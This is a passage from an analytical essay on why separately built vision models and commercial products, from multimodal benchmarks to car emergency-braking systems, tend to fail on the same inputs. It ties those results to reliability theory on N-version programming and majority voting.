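Both models mismatched about 2,000 pairs of captioned photographs. Annotators discarded around 800 of these pairs because one caption could describe both photographs. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the remaining captions, and the developers kept a question and its answer for a photograph only if two people independently agreed on the answer. A second collection brought the English part of the benchmark to 7,600 combinations of image and question.

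The combinations come in groups of four, with two photographs and two questions. Each question has a different answer for each photograph, so a model that ignores the picture can't do well. The strictest score gives a point only if all four answers are right:

| | Single answers correct | Groups correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
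| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 79.9% | 36.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 68.9% | 14.8% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

The newest of these scores are from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models.

Group scoring makes the gap look larger than it does on single answers. If o3's errors fell at random, its 86.1% accuracy on single answers would give it 0.861⁴, or about 55%, of groups right, which is almost exactly its score. The same calculation gives LLaVA-1.5 about 23%, but it scored only 14.8%. Its errors were spread over more groups than they would be by chance, as expected of a model that often gives the same answer for both pictures.

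The group scores prove that the weaker models missed some of the same groups, but not that the best ones did. LLaVA-1.5 missed 85.2% of the groups and GPT-4o missed 60.4%, so they must both have missed at least 45.6%. The misses for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro add up to only 97.6%, so those two models could have missed entirely different groups. Even two models that missed the same group may have gone wrong on different photographs within it.

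The encoder can't explain all of the difficulty. Four versions of Molmo used the same encoder design with different language models, and their group scores ranged from 14.7% to 29.3%. LLaVA-OneVision's group score rose from 15.6% to 28.8% when its language model grew from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. A larger language model shouldn't have helped nearly as much if the encoder's features had lacked the necessary information.

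Some of the remaining errors come from a bias towards certain answers. Many models leaned towards "yes" on yes-or-no questions and "B" on multiple-choice ones. To measure the effect, the developers adjusted the cutoff between the probabilities a model gave to the two answers until each answer was chosen for two of the four combinations. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 14.4% to 49.7%.

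The adjustment relies on knowing that each group has two of each answer, which raises the score for guessing from 1 in 16 to 1 in 6. But the gains are much larger than that, so the models' probabilities often distinguished the photographs correctly even when their answers didn't. Models that lean towards "yes" will fail together on questions whose answer is "no", whether or not they share an encoder.

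### Blurring the evidence

If the information gets through the encoder, it might still have little effect on the answer. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested this by blurring the part of a picture that a question asks about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", for example, software looks for a spoon and blurs that region. Zhang then measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed:

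VSI = KL( *f*(· | *x*, *q*) ‖ *f*(· | *x*_blurred, *q*) ).

Here *f* is the model's probability for each possible next word given picture *x* and question *q*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when the two sets are identical. Zhang called a model insensitive to an item if this visual sensitivity index was below 0.05.

Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of items fell below that threshold. The models also tended to be insensitive to the same items. The index's rank correlation between two models averaged 0.40, and it was 0.37 even for models from different families.

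Zhang attributes the agreement to the encoders all being trained to match pictures with captions. The study had no comparison group of encoders trained differently. A simpler explanation is that blurring a small or easily recognised object may have little effect on any model.

The relation between insensitivity and error also varied with the type of question. When asked whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of items wrong in the fifth where it was least sensitive and none in the fifth where it was most sensitive. On the CLIP-blind pairs, it got 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

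To test whether the encoders' features contained information about the blur, Zhang trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features to tell blurred pictures from clean ones. On 83 pictures to which Qwen3-VL was insensitive, the classifiers were right 72% to 79% of the time, depending on the encoder, but the models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of them. Zhang concludes that the encoders represent the evidence but the language models fail to use it.

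The experiment supports only part of that. Features can indicate that a region is blurred without recording which way a dog faces, and a blurred sofa may still be recognizable, in which case the answer shouldn't change. The two percentages also have different baselines, since guessing "blurred" or "clean" is right half the time. Qwen3-VL's rate of change is low partly because the test pictures were selected based on its own insensitivity.

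The most relevant cases are 11 items that Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all got wrong with high confidence while being insensitive to the blur. Zhang shows six of them. Two are photographs in which the models answered that a clearly visible object was absent, two come from the CLIP-blind pairs, and two show coloured shapes rather than real scenes. Each model gave its wrong answer a probability above 99% in all six.

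These three models had different encoders, so a single shared encoder can't explain their shared errors. Two of them come from Alibaba and may share much of their training. Their matching wrong answers add little evidence of a common cause, because a question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer.

Zhang found the 11 items by searching for exactly this combination, so the items show that such failures exist but not how often they happen. Dividing 11 by the size of the benchmarks wouldn't give a usable rate, because on one benchmark Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced meaningless repeated text for 333 of 500 questions, and Zhang left those out of the accuracy figures.

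### Questions about what a picture implies

Recent encoders label more than 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, but many everyday questions require more than naming an object. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 522 tasks whose answers are not directly visible. One asks whether the "T" in a shop sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra wrongly answered that it would. The letter and the stop sign line up in the photograph, but the stop sign isn't directly below the letter.

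Another task pairs an image of a robot lying upside down with the question of what it would need to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol's answer was power and a program for the motors. The reference answer is that somebody has to turn the robot over.

The team rejected questions that needed specialist knowledge or that a closer view of the picture would answer. Three further reviewers had to agree on each answer. The team kept 522 of 3,466 proposed tasks, of which 288 use a still image and 234 use a video. Unlike ImageNet-A's photographs, the tasks didn't have to defeat a particular model to be included.

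| | All tasks | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.3% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 47.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra without the images or videos | 6.6% | 2.4% | 11.7% |

GPT-6 Astra was the best of 25 models. The last row shows that general knowledge alone is seldom enough to answer the questions. However, in that test the model was told not to guess if it lacked information, and it might well have scored higher if it had been required to guess.

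Some of the reference answers are debatable. One task is to judge whether two more books would fit on a shelf in front of a separator. GPT-6 Astra answered that there was too little space, but the reference answer is that there is enough if the other books are pushed along. Ambiguous questions like this can make several models appear to fail together, much as wrong labels do in ImageNet. People scored 93.1%, which suggests that only a small share of the tasks are affected.

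### The same cause in 80% of failures

Guo and colleagues report that different models tend to fail each of these tasks for the same reason. They sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 of the models by cause, such as misjudging a size or missing a decisive clue. Among the 503 tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models made the same kind of error.

The threshold of five models is easy to reach, because on average about 16 of the 24 models (68%) failed each task. If their failures were independent, practically every task would have had at least five failures. But 19 tasks had fewer, so some tasks were easy for nearly all the models. This is evidence that the models tend to fail on the same tasks, though the report gives no joint failure rate for any two models.

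The figure of 80% needs a baseline too. With eleven equally common causes, two failures would match 9% of the time, but the causes were far from equally common, and the leading one depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | Tasks | Most common cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something fits or is feasible | 41 | Size or fit | 62% |
| What somebody can reach | 27 | Size or fit | 56% |
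| What drives an ongoing event | 33 | Missed clue | 47% |
| Hidden things and properties | 58 | Hidden quantity | 44% |
| What happens next | 51 | Direction something faces | 42% |
| Social roles and norms | 59 | Object or role misidentified | 40% |
| What somebody thinks or wants | 51 | Missed clue | 39% |
| Patterns | 32 | Object or role misidentified | 33% |
| The view from another position | 50 | Direction something faces | 28% |
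| Changes and consequences | 70 | Overlap in the picture taken for alignment in space | 28% |
| What happened earlier | 50 | Object or role misidentified | 23% |

Weighted by the number of tasks, the most common cause accounts for 39% of failures on average. If the cause of each failure were random, following the distribution for that type of task, the leading cause among a task's roughly 17 failures would have a slightly larger share by chance, and the median share would be roughly 40% to 45%. The reported 80% is well above that.

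That still doesn't show that the models failed for the same reason. Claude Opus 5, one of the tested models, labelled the cause of each error using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The wording of a question can largely determine the label. If a question asks whether two books fit on a shelf, "misjudged size or fit" is the obvious label for any wrong answer, whatever caused it. My baseline accounts for differences between types of task but not between individual questions, and differences between questions could explain much of the remaining gap.

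Guo and colleagues had three models from different companies check one another's grading, and the three agreed on more than 95% of the verdicts. The check covered whether answers were right but not why they were wrong. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers matched. Every model that fails on the falling "T" must give the same wrong answer, but a question about which balloon needs the most air has several possible wrong answers. The 80% therefore mostly reflects what kind of question the models got wrong, and doesn't establish whether they failed through the same mechanism.

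The labels suggest that many failures came from misjudging how things were arranged, or what followed from the arrangement, rather than from failing to recognize them. For still images, misidentified objects, people or roles made up only 18% of failures. Another 18% involved the direction something faced, 16% involved size or fit, and 15% involved mistaking an overlap in the picture for alignment in space.

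Guo and colleagues got better evidence about the causes by giving four models software to crop, enlarge and re-examine the material in 388 of the tasks. All four improved, by 4.9 to 20.5 percentage points. Their combined failures from missed clues fell from 154 to 110, and those from misjudged size or fit fell from 137 to 105. Failures from confusing overlap with alignment fell only from 102 to 101.

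That pattern makes sense, because enlarging a flat picture doesn't add depth. It also suggests that at least some labels correspond to real differences between failures. But magnification may not account for all of the improvement, since Claude Opus 5 also reasoned much longer with the software, averaging almost 44,000 tokens per task compared with about 2,900 without it.

### Easy to describe, hard to question

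Models can do much better on similar pictures when they choose what to mention. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) asked models to describe 200 images in one sentence each. Half were film stills of complicated social situations, and half were everyday photographs from MSCOCO. Descriptions from recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, matched a reference description about as well as the best human descriptions did. Errors such as overlooking, misnaming or inventing objects had almost disappeared.

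Social situations were also the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks are quite different. A one-sentence description can leave out whatever the model would have got wrong, while a question about who in the room is paying least attention requires a specific answer. Murlidaran and Eckstein also scored descriptions by their overall similarity in meaning, so a small but important mistake may barely affect the score. Some of the films may also have been in the models' training data.

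## Products from different makers that fail under the same conditions

Most of the shared failures described so far come from research models, but people depend on finished products. When one company's product fails on a picture, trying a competitor's helps only if that one doesn't fail on the same picture.

### Three services, one face

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measured how often switching to another service would not have helped. They used records of how commercial services answered standard test sets between 2020 and 2022. The image services, from Google, Microsoft and Face++, had to pick which of seven emotions a face showed.

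If the three services erred independently, the share of photographs that all of them got wrong would be the product of their error rates. On the test set FER+, that is 0.156 × 0.316 × 0.323, or 1.6%. The actual share was 6.6%. The other three sets gave similar results:

| Test set | Photographs | Error rates of the three services | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
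| RAFDB | 15,300 | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| AFNET | 287,400 | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| EXPW | 31,500 | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| FER+ | 6,400 | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

The services failed together roughly four to six times as often as they would have by chance. When the most accurate service got a face wrong, both of the others were also wrong 42% to 67% of the time, depending on the test set. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened 10% to 13% of the time.

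Emotion recognition is hard to test because the "right" answer is only what people think a face expresses, and researchers dispute how much a face reveals. In FER+, ten people labelled each photograph, so their disagreement can be used to measure how ambiguous a face is. The services failed together more often on faces that the labellers disagreed about, so ambiguity explains some of the overlap. But they also failed together more often than chance predicts on faces that the labellers found clear, and relative to chance, the excess was largest on the clearer faces.

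Toups and colleagues also asked whether a simple split between hard and easy pictures could produce the overlap. If a quarter of the photographs in RAFDB are hard, and each service's error rate on them is 2.5 times its average, then its error rate on the rest must be half its average. If the services also err independently within each group, all three will be wrong on about 15.1% of the photographs, almost exactly the observed figure.

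If the same quarter of the photographs were hard for all three services, that would be enough to explain their shared failures, but not why those photographs are hard. The faces in them might be blurred, or the three companies' training data might share a gap. Toups and colleagues could not test for shared data or components because so little is known about how the companies built their services.

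The overlap also persisted as services improved, because an improving service was less likely to fix errors that both its competitors shared. Across eleven test sets of images, speech and text, these shared errors made up 27% of the errors the service could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. One company's improvement therefore did little to help people whom every service had failed.

The researchers found a different pattern in 656 photographs of skin lesions, which two programs had classified as malignant or benign. Biopsies supplied the right answers. On the 356 lesions that two dermatologists both classified correctly, the programs' errors overlapped about as much as chance predicts. The excess appeared on lesions that the dermatologists got wrong, so difficulty for people may explain much more of the overlap here than it did for faces. (Two doctors are not many, and their own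 errors overlapped even more than the programs' did.)

Shared failures also varied with skin colour. On the darkest skin, the two programs failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind.

### Failing the same group

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three companies' systems for classifying faces as male or female, and all three erred most on darker-skinned women. They also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, two standard collections of face images. If the companies relied on similarly unbalanced collections, that could explain the shared weakness.

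Systems can have their highest error rates on the same group without failing on the same people, just as models can do worst on the same ImageNet-X factors without getting the same images wrong. An audit that reports only error rates by group therefore can't show how often the systems fail together.

Later work on other tasks has not always found more errors on darker skin. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs. These are research models rather than the software in any particular car. The table shows the average share of pedestrians that the detectors missed:

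| Pedestrians | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. The average difference was 20.14 percentage points over day and night combined. For skin tone, the average difference was 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant.

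Three of the detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often than darker-skinned people. All three extract image features with a pretrained network of the same design, ResNeXt-101. A fourth detector without that network also tended to miss lighter-skinned people more often, so the evidence that the shared design causes the gap is weak.

Size probably explains much of the difference in detection between children and adults. Children take up less of the picture, and the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to be small. Comparing children and adults of the same apparent size would show whether anything else is involved.

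At night, the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians missed 69%, 76%, 83% and 93% of the children. Even if no two of them detected the same child, at least 21% of the children must have been missed by all four. The four general-purpose detectors missed between 34% and 62%, so there may have been no child whom all four missed.

### Flashing lights

The lights of a parked police car or ambulance can also disrupt detection in the dark. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing real products by using cameras from seven driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's. They did not have access to the makers' software, so they ran the footage through four openly available detectors, all trained on MSCOCO.

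In one test, the team filmed a Honda Civic with a red and blue light bar for 30 seconds and switched the lights on halfway through. While the lights were off, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 90%. Once the lights came on, the confidence of at least three detectors fluctuated, at times dropping below 40%. In one frame, the confidence of a detector called SSD was only 3%. A system that ignores low-confidence detections would act as if the car were not there.

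The team has good evidence that the lights were responsible. With a blue light bar flashing, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rhythm that a light sensor pointed at the bar recorded. This is one of the better demonstrations of a common cause, because the lights were the only thing the team switched. However, it doesn't give a joint failure rate, because two detectors can follow the same rhythm without losing the car in the same frames.

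Confidence stayed high in good ambient light. The detector Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of the frames with the blue bar, but a fifth of its scores fell below 0.4 with the red and blue bar. Tracking software, which links detections across frames, did not make up for the lost detections.

Feldman and colleagues then built a program that filters out the glare and adds a second copy of the detector, trained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights. It raised average confidence by 0.20 for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, which would make sense if the original training data had too few night scenes with emergency lights. But the program also keeps everything the original detector found, so some improvement was likely whatever the cause.

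Crashes between Teslas and parked emergency vehicles prompted the study, but one company's failures can't show that separately trained systems fail alike. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told the researchers that it knew of "some" driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. This hints at a broader problem, but NHTSA did not name the makers.

### Reflective clothing

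Tests of complete cars include the makers' own software, though they seldom reveal which part failed. Twenty carmakers now fit some version of automatic emergency braking to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American testing body funded by insurers.

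Many automatic emergency braking systems brake later for pedestrians in the dark. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*. They estimated that the average system could avoid an adult dummy at closing speeds of up to 67 km/h by day, but only up to 49 km/h at night with low beams. With high beams, performance was close to the daytime level, so poor lighting was probably the main cause.

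Reflective clothing makes people easier for human drivers to see at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether it also helps automatic braking, using a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. All three cars used cameras to detect pedestrians, and two also had radar. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy moving across a crosswalk. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

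The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of its 59. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much each car slowed on average with low beams. The three figures in each cell are for no street lighting, 10 lux and 20 lux, the level that US guidance recommends for crosswalks:

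| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0%, 9%, 39% | 30%, 31%, 84% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| White | 0%, 95%, 62% | 38%, 33%, 32% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 58%, 62% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 82%, 100% |

The clearest shared failure is in the last row. At 20 lux, the Honda and the Mazda both slowed for the dummy in plain black, but neither slowed at all when it wore strips. The Honda also never slowed for the dummy in the jacket, while the Mazda slowed more for it than for the dummy in black, except at 20 lux. So "reflective clothing" is too broad a description of their shared failure.

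Without street lighting, the Honda didn't slow for any of the four outfits with its low beams on, so the strips made no difference. With its high beams on, it slowed by 40% for the dummy in black.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars may have seen the strips as separate pieces rather than a whole person, but they don't know. They also suggest that the tests may be a common cause, because testing organisations use dummies built to set requirements, which may encourage carmakers to design software that recognises those dummies and little else. In the standard IIHS test, the dummies wear a black shirt and blue trousers.

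The Forester's results show that a car already on sale in 2023 could handle the strips. The test covered only three cars, so it can't show how common the problem is. Its collision rates also don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose the outfits and lighting, and real safety clothing usually has strips on bright fabric rather than black.

### Tests from 2026

A larger 2026 test by the German motoring club ADAC found similar failures in more makes. Fakti.bg's *ADAC: Some emergency braking systems do not see children* gives the results for six cars: a BYD Seal, a Dacia Duster, a Hyundai Tucson, a Mercedes CLA, an Opel Astra and a Tesla Model Y. ADAC first found a speed at which each car could still avoid a dummy without reflective clothing at night, then changed the clothing.

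All six cars avoided an adult dummy in a simple warning vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all when it wore standard reflective workwear. All six recognised a child in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes recognised a child with reflective clothing and a school backpack.

Each car had avoided hitting the plain dummy at the same speed, so the clothing probably caused the failures. The success with the vest suggests that reflective material alone isn't the problem, which fits the idea that strips elsewhere on the body break up its outline. But if ADAC set each speed close to the car's limit, even a short delay would have caused a collision. The test may therefore show a modest weakness in some cars and a complete failure to recognise the pedestrian in others.

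ADAC attributes the problem mainly to how the software classifies road users and thinks updates could fix it in many cars. It still advises people to wear reflective clothing, because the benefit of being visible to human drivers outweighs the risk. Neither the law nor the approved test protocols require cars to recognise pedestrians in such clothing, so carmakers have all had the same weak incentive to work on the problem.

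Some shared failures may have little to do with vision. The American motoring association AAA tested four 2026 models whose automatic braking also covers junctions. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) reports that all four avoided every collision in a standardised left-turn test. When another vehicle turned into their path, the Chevrolet Equinox, Ford Explorer and Hyundai Tucson crashed, but the Tesla Model Y did not. The three cars may have failed to detect the other vehicle, or their makers may not have designed the systems to brake in that situation. The Tucson did not respond in left-turn runs without a turn signal, which suggests that rules about when to brake can matter as much as what the cameras detect.

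Products sold under different brands can also come from the same maker. In October 2026, IIHS (2026) published its first crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickups, and many were marginal or poor. Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War* lists the pedestrian ratings for eleven models. Only the Chevrolet Express and GMC Savana were rated poor, and the four models rated marginal included the Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra. General Motors owns both brands, so these matching results are not evidence that separately developed systems fail alike.

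## Joint failure and redundancy: the theory and the trials

Engineers had a theory of joint failure long before neural networks were common. It grew out of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system votes on the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. The engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, and people who run several vision models hope the same of their models.

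### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if the teams that wrote them had no contact. Their argument applies equally well to image models. If a development process, such as training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from a random starting point, were run many times, some share *θ*(*x*) of the resulting models would get image *x* wrong. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call *θ* the difficulty function.

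Now draw two models separately from the process and show them the same image. Neither training run affects the other, so the probability that both get the image wrong is *θ*(*x*)². The operator doesn't know which image will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average over all the images that the system will meet:

P(both wrong) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. E[*θ*] is the failure rate of an average model, *p*, so the first term is *p*², the rate at which two models would fail together if their errors were independent. Because a variance can't be negative, two models from the same process fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if all images are equally hard.

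Eckhardt and Lee explain joint failure with two coins that come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Seeing one tail makes the 60% condition more likely, and so makes a second tail more likely. In the same way, one model's failure is evidence that the image is hard, which makes the other model's failure more likely.

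"Hard" covers anything that makes the process go wrong, including a dark scene, a misleading bird feeder or a faulty label, and the theory doesn't distinguish between these causes. It also implies that a low failure rate is no sign of independence. Models that fail only on one rare kind of image would be strongly dependent, even though models with a 30% chance of failing on every image would be independent.

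### What kappa measures

The same reasoning gives a simple meaning to error consistency. Two models from one process agree if both are wrong, with probability E[*θ*²], or both are right, with probability E[(1 − *θ*)²]. These add up to

observed agreement = 1 − 2*p* + 2E[*θ*²].

The formula that Geirhos and colleagues use for expected agreement becomes 1 − 2*p* + 2*p*² when both models have failure rate *p*. The difference between the two is 2Var(*θ*). Kappa divides this difference by 1 minus the expected agreement, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so

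κ = Var(*θ*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

The denominator is the largest variance that *θ* can have when its mean is *p*. It reaches that maximum when every image defeats either all of the models or none of them. Kappa is therefore the variance in difficulty as a fraction of its maximum. The value of about 0.7 among Meding and colleagues' ResNet-18 variants means that most of ImageNet's photographs were close to one extreme or the other for that family of networks. (The equation describes the average over many pairs from one process, and a particular pair can depart from it.)

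Kappa also determines how much a second model helps. If the first model gets an image wrong, the probability that the second does too is

*p* + κ(1 − *p*).

With a kappa of 0.64, the chance that a second model also fails on an image the first gets wrong is 67.6% if each model fails on 10% of images, and 64.4% if each fails on 1%. The second model therefore gets only about a third of those images right. If kappa stays the same, cutting both models' failure rates tenfold makes joint failures about ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if their errors were independent.

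### What a majority vote does to hard images

Suppose 90% of images are easy, with a difficulty of 0.02, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.82. This is a simplification, but a similar split was enough to reproduce the joint failures of the three emotion-recognition services. Each model fails on 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10% of the images. Two models fail together on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. The variance of difficulty is 0.0576, so kappa is 0.0576 / 0.09 = 0.64. These figures match those in the first worked example of kappa.

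A majority vote of three models fails if at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3*θ*² − 2*θ*³ for an image of difficulty *θ*. That is 0.1% for the easy images and 91.4% for the hard ones. Overall, the vote fails on about 9.3% of images, hardly better than a single model. Adding more models makes it worse:

| Models | Majority wrong | Majority wrong, if independent | All wrong |
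|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 9.8% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Very many | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

A vote among very many models gets an image wrong if most of the models do, so its failure rate approaches the share of images with a difficulty above one half, which is 10% here. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven program versions work best and adding more makes the vote less reliable. They also prove that voting helps on average if no input causes more than half of the possible programs to fail.

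Even then, voting may help much less than independence suggests. In another of their examples, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A vote of five cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, while the independence formula predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee made up these distributions for illustration because nobody had measured a real one.

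The last column of the table applies to a system that needs only one model to be right. A car could brake whenever any of its models detects a pedestrian, and it would then miss a pedestrian only if all of them did. Littlewood and colleagues concentrate on this arrangement because protection systems in power plants can use it, allowing either of two channels to shut the plant down. The arrangement also causes more false alarms, since any one model can trigger the brakes by mistake.

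Classifiers with many classes can also give different wrong labels to the same image. If two of three models do this and the third is right, there is no majority, and the system could pass the image to a person. Eckhardt and Lee still count this as a failure because they assume that nobody could take over in time. That assumption is reasonable for a self-driving car about to hit someone, but too pessimistic for a program that sorts photographs overnight.

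### Models from two different processes

The two models need not come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each process its own difficulty function. If process A produces one model and process B the other, then

P(both wrong) = E[*θ*_A *θ*_B] = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B).

The covariance is positive if images that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easier for B. It must be negative for the models to fail together less often than independence predicts.

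To see how demanding that condition is, suppose that each process finds 10% of images hard, with the same difficulties as before, but not necessarily the same 10%:

| Images that are hard for both | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same images) | 6.8% |
| 5% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| None | 0.4% |

If the two sets of hard images were unrelated, they would overlap on 1% of all images, and the models would fail together exactly as often as independence predicts. For the models to fail together less often, the two processes must share fewer hard images than that. This is unlikely for photographs, since some are too dark or too badly labelled for any model to get right. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. But diversity can still be worthwhile without negative covariance, since halving the shared hard images in this example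 nearly halves the joint failure rate.

Choosing a different process is not always an improvement, though. Littlewood and colleagues point out that models from process B may fail on quite different inputs from those from process A and still be so unreliable that two models from A would be the better pair. If a good model fails on 5% of images and a weak one on 60%, with independent errors, they fail together on 3%. Two good models whose errors have a kappa of 0.5 would fail together on only 2.6%.

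Diversity can also make a majority vote worse. For example, three rare kinds of picture might each make up 1% of the total, and models from each of three processes might always fail on two of those kinds, with a different pair for each process. Every model then fails on 2% of pictures. A vote between three models from the same process also fails on 2%, but a vote between one model from each process fails on 3%, because two of the three models get each rare kind wrong. But those three models never all fail at once, so a system that needed only one correct answer would never fail.

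Sharing a pretrained component increases the overlap in models' failures. Suppose that half of all vision encoders lose a certain detail, and that every model built on such an encoder fails on an image where the detail matters. The probability that two models both fail is 1/4 if their encoders are chosen independently and 1/2 if they use the same encoder, although the image is no harder for either model on its own.

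The theory also applies to cars that combine cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Poor light affects a camera much more than a radar, so pairing them should reduce the covariance. Littlewood and colleagues accept that different sensors can reduce shared physical failures, but warn that this doesn't guarantee independent faults in the software that interprets the signals. In the test of reflective clothing, at least one of the two cars that usually hit the dummy had radar as well as cameras. It is unclear from the collisions whether the radar failed to detect the dummy or the software disregarded its signal. Measuring the joint failure rate would require each sensor's detections for the same scenes.

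### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence used ordinary programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew not to discuss the work with one another.

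Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable: six never failed, and the worst got 99% of the tests right. If their errors had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They actually did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson firmly rejected independence. Training at a particular university didn't explain the shared faults, since all those they had analysed involved programs from both universities.

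Their counts also show how much redundancy would have helped. Averaged over every possible pair and trio of programs, the failures per million tests come to:

| | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| A majority of three fails | 37 | 1.1 |

Pairs of programs failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicts, but a second program would still have caught 98% of the first one's failures. Two typical ImageNet classifiers would do far worse. The chance-corrected overlap between the programs was only about 0.02, compared with 0.7 for Meding and colleagues' networks. This is partly because the programs differed greatly in reliability, which limits how far their failures can overlap. Even within that limit, an average pair could have failed together up to about 119 times per million tests, nine times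 the actual figure.

These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Any trio whose vote failed even once was less reliable than each of the six programs that never failed. But a developer with only one program can't count on getting one of those six. One of the 27 programs caused about half of all the failures, and voting protects a developer from relying on that program alone. Littlewood and colleagues compare diversity to insurance for this reason.

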